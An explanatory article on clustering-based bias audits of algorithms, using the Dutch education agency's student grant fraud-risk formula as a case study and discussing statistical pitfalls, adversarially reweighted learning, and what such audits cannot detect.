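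The auditor first chooses a bias metric, a number that measures how each person fares. It can record the algorithm's decision (for example, 1 for people flagged as a fraud risk and 0 for everyone else) or whether the algorithm made a mistake. Holstege and colleagues treat high values as bad, but according to the manual for their software, Algorithm Audit's *unsupervised bias detection*, users should code the harmful outcome as 0. An auditor who confuses the two conventions will single out the people who fare best.

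The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put everyone in a single cluster.
2. Among the clusters not yet tried, pick the one in which the metric has the largest standard deviation.
3. Split it in two using the features. For numerical features, k-means assigns each person to the nearer of two centres, which are the average features of each half. For categories, k-modes uses the most common values instead of averages.
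4. Keep the split if at least one half has an average metric no lower than the original cluster's, and both halves contain at least a chosen minimum number of people.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

The first condition in step 4 always holds, because a cluster's average lies between the averages of its two halves. If the auditor allows enough rounds, only the minimum cluster size stops the splitting.

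The algorithm uses the metric's standard deviation to choose which cluster to split next, but it splits that cluster using only the features. It therefore finds groups of similar people and then compares how they fare. It can miss a disadvantaged group whose members are spread across these clusters. With a yes-or-no metric, the standard deviation is largest when half the people in a cluster have the bad outcome, so the algorithm splits such a cluster before one where 95 per cent do.

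### Why the clusters need fresh data

Suppose a lender rejects 20 per cent of its applicants at random, and an auditor divides 1,000 applicants into five clusters of 200. The clusters' rejection rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points. If the auditor picks the cluster with the highest rate, that rate will on average be 4.1 points above the rate for all other applicants. About one time in five, at least one cluster will differ significantly from the rest at the 5 per cent level.

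If the auditor instead assigns another 1,000 applicants to the clusters with the nearest centres, the cluster that looked worst will on average have the same rejection rate as the rest. Testing only that cluster gives a false finding 5 per cent of the time. Testing all five on the new data raises the risk to one in five again, so the auditor should test each at the 1 per cent level. This adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, makes real differences harder to detect.

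Holstege and colleagues confirmed both points in 1,000 simulations with five clusters and 1,000 people. When the metric had the same average in every cluster, they still found substantial differences in the data used for clustering, but not in data they had set aside. Without the Bonferroni correction, the rate of false findings was well above 5 per cent even in the set-aside data.

The danger is greater if the metric also affects the splits. A version developed for the City of Amsterdam, described on openresearch.amsterdam, adds the algorithm's errors to the features. If the errors have too much weight, the method puts everyone the algorithm misjudged in one cluster and everyone else in another. The difference in error rates would then be enormous, but the people in each cluster might have nothing else in common. The Amsterdam researchers tried different weights to avoid this.

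If the metric is a model's prediction, clusters with different features will usually have different average predictions, even on fresh data and even if the model has learned only noise. Holstege and colleagues suggest a permutation test for auditors who want to disregard such differences. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the training outcomes and retrains the model, then checks whether the original model's predictions differ more between clusters than the retrained models' predictions do.

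### How the Dutch government scored students

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) used a simple formula to decide which students to investigate for grant fraud. Students living away from their parents could receive a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who had given a false address. The formula added points for a student's age and distance from their parents' home, made a small adjustment for discrepancies in the records, and multiplied the total by a factor for type of education. The factor was 1.2 for lower vocational courses, 1.1 for higher vocational courses, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university.

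Younger students and those living closer to their parents got more points. For example, a 21-year-old living 3 kilometres from their parents got 65 points. On a lower vocational course this became a score of 78, above DUO's high-risk threshold of 60, while at university it became 52, which DUO classed as medium risk.

DUO staff then worked through lists of students in order of risk and chose whom to investigate. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, DUO checked about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation. Here, a non-European background means that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

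### What the clustering found

Holstege and colleagues obtained records of all 248,649 students who received the grant in February 2014. They left out 34,050 whom the formula had not scored, usually because DUO did not know how far they lived from their parents. The features were the formula's three main inputs (education, age and distance), and the metric was whether the formula classed a student as high risk.

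They used 80 per cent of the remaining 214,599 records to form clusters and set aside the rest for testing. To choose the minimum cluster size, they tried values from 5,000 to 30,000 and kept the one that best separated the clusters by risk. The algorithm produced three clusters.

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 56,354 | 123,203 | 35,042 |
| Typical education | University | Higher professional | Vocational |
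| Typical distance from parents | Far | Slightly more often 20–50 km | Near |
| High risk, in the test data | 3.4% | 18.9% | 49.5% |
| High risk among all other students in the test data | 25.6% | 20.8% | 14.0% |
| Non-European migration background | 10% | 17% | 41% |

All three differences in risk were statistically significant, even the 2-point difference for cluster 2. Cluster 3, where the formula classed half of the students as high risk, also contained more students aged 15 to 18 or over 24 than average.

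The last row comes from separate data because neither DUO nor the auditors had individual records of migration background. The national statistics office calculated the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance. Every student with a given combination belongs to the same cluster, so the researchers could average these shares to get the share for each cluster. The results should be nearly exact, apart from rounding and the omission of very small groups.

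They repeated the analysis on students from 2019, when most grant recipients were on vocational courses. This time the algorithm found two clusters. In one, the formula classed 46 per cent of students as high risk, and 36 per cent of students had a non-European background. In the other, these figures were 17 and 14 per cent.

### What the comparison validates

The comparison shows that students in the worst-treated cluster were much more likely than others to have a non-European background. The clustering could not have revealed this by itself, because the algorithm would have found the same clusters with the same significance levels even if migration background had been equally common in every type of education, at every age and at every distance. Without the outside statistics, an auditor would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which is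 already clear from the formula.

The test on new data is also weaker evidence here than it would be elsewhere, because the three features almost completely determine the score and so leave little chance variation to mistake for a pattern. The researchers also chose a case in which discrimination was already known. They did not run the method on comparable government algorithms known to be fair, so the audit does not show how often a flagged cluster would be unrelated to a protected group.

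Cluster 3 also only partly matched the group of students with a non-European background. Based on the table, about 65 per cent of scored students with that background were outside the cluster, and 59 per cent of the students in it had a Dutch or other European background. The clusters therefore give a poor estimate of the gap between the groups.

Algorithm Audit, the Dutch organisation that developed the clustering software, also carried out the official audit, *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). It reports that 36 per cent of the students classed as high risk in 2014 had a non-European background. Together with the cluster figures, this implies that the formula classed about 37 per cent of scored students with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 16 per cent of others. A weighted estimate based only on the three clusters would put the gap between the two groups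 at about 10 points instead of 22. Within each cluster, students with a non-European background were more likely to have the features that raised the score.

The choice of settings also affects which students are flagged. In an earlier run on the same 214,599 students, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, the flagged cluster contained only students on higher vocational courses. It left out all students on lower vocational courses, 63 per cent of whom had a non-European background, the highest share for any type of education. An auditor who assumed this cluster described the disadvantaged group would have overlooked the students most likely to belong to that group.

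Excluding students without a score had a large effect in 2019. Many migrants, including refugees, had no score because DUO did not know their parents' address. When the official audit counted everyone who received the grant, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be in a high-risk category. Among students with a score, however, the published figures imply that the formula classed those with a non-European background as high risk more often than others.

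The clustering also covered only the formula, while much of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to investigate. In 2014, staff selected students with a non-European background 6.2 times as often as students of Dutch origin. Even among students whom the formula classed as high risk, the ratio was 5.5. The official audit did not establish why, but it mentions a possible cause in the work instructions, such as a rule that excluded student housing from home visits. An auditor could examine this stage by running the clustering algorithm again with selection for investigation as the metric.

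### Giving more weight to errors during training

A related method corrects a model instead of auditing it. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train two models together. The first, called the learner, predicts the outcome. The second, called the adversary, gives each person a weight based on their features and recorded outcome, and it tries to make the learner's weighted error as large as possible. The weight of person i is

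λᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

where n is the number of people, the sum runs over all of them, and f is the adversary's output, between 0 and 1. Everyone has a weight of at least 1, and the average is 2. The learner then adjusts its predictions to reduce the weighted error, and the two models continue to take turns.

A simple adversary can raise the weights only for broad regions of features and outcomes, not for isolated individuals. In Lahoti and colleagues' tests, a linear adversary worked best. On the Adult census data, the method raised the AUC from 0.875 to 0.942 for the smallest protected group and from 0.867 to 0.881 for the group with the least accurate predictions. On the COMPAS criminal records, the AUC for the group with the least accurate predictions fell from 0.674 to 0.658.

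They attribute the poor result for COMPAS partly to unreliable outcomes in the records. To test the effect of such errors, they reversed a random share of the outcomes in Adult's training data and measured how well the resulting models predicted correct outcomes for women. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong outcomes rose. The adversary gives more weight to people whose outcomes the learner predicts badly, but it cannot distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong record. An older method, which gives more weight to the largest errors wherever they occur, performed much worse once more than 20 per cent of outcomes were wrong.

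An auditor who looks for clusters of prediction errors can also mistake recording errors for model errors. If one branch of a bank often records repaid loans as defaults, its customers will look like a group for whom the model works badly. The auditor should check a sample of the original records before blaming the model. Neither the search nor the record check helps if the recorded outcomes themselves result from discrimination, as salaries may. If a group is underpaid and the model predicts its low salaries accurately, there will be no cluster of errors to find.

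### A flagged cluster as a lead

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination, and they present its results as a starting point for human experts. A cluster that does not match a protected group can still be useful, because investigators can use it to decide which rule or group of people to examine first.

Under European law, such a lead can result in a finding of discrimination. Holstege and colleagues cite a case about Spanish pension rules that disadvantaged part-time workers. Part-time work is not a protected characteristic, but more than 80 per cent of Spain's part-time workers in 2012 were women, and the Court of Justice of the European Union found indirect discrimination. A clustering algorithm could have flagged the part-time workers, but the case also needed statistics on their sex and a judgment about whether the rules were justified.

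Sometimes the treatment of the cluster is objectionable in itself. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had broken the GDPR by distinguishing between students without an objective justification for its risk factors. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profiling discriminated by socio-economic status as well as by race. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that in 2026 a Dutch state commission recommended that public bodies stop using data-driven profiling.

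Investigators can also conclude that a difference is acceptable. OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) describes a test of the clustering tool on a model that labels social media posts as true or false. The model labelled true posts as false more often for a cluster of users who tended to have verified accounts and many followers. A commission of six experts found no direct link to a legally protected group, but noted that these features could be proxies for socio-economic status. It judged that the difference could be justified under certain conditions, partly because prominent users can spread disinformation more widely.

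But following up a lead takes time, and some leads are due to chance. In the same test, the tool flagged another cluster because the model missed false posts 13 percentage points more often there. That cluster had only 46 members, so the margin of error for its rate could be as large as 14 points. An auditor therefore has a much stronger reason to follow up a cluster after confirming the difference on new data.

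### Protected groups that clustering cannot find

The Amsterdam researchers suggest using residuals as the metric for regression models. As with Barik and Honorio's recovered labels, features already in the regression are of little use for finding the clusters. In the salary example, if the auditor fits pay to experience alone and then splits employees at ten years of experience, the average residuals of the two clusters differ by only 0.15, although the gap between the unrecorded groups is 6.

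Features outside the regression are more useful, but only if the protected group is more common in some clusters than in others. Suppose the two groups in the firm have the same experience, and the auditor clusters employees by postcode and school, which have no direct effect on pay. The clusters then act like inferred labels with random errors, so attenuation makes the difference between their average residuals smaller than the difference between the two groups. The next table shows this for two clusters of equal size, A and B. The last column gives the number of employees at which the difference between the clusters equals two standard errors.

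| Favoured group's share of A and B | Difference in average residual | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 3.6 | 50 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.2 | 500 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

In the last row, the firm underpays half its workforce by 6, but every cluster has the same average residual. An audit that clusters by postcode could easily miss underpayment of women in this way, since most neighbourhoods have about as many women as men. Finding no disadvantaged cluster is therefore not evidence that an organisation treats protected groups equally. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which is not guaranteed to bring any improvement for a protected group if neither the features nor the outcomes contain information about who belongs to it.
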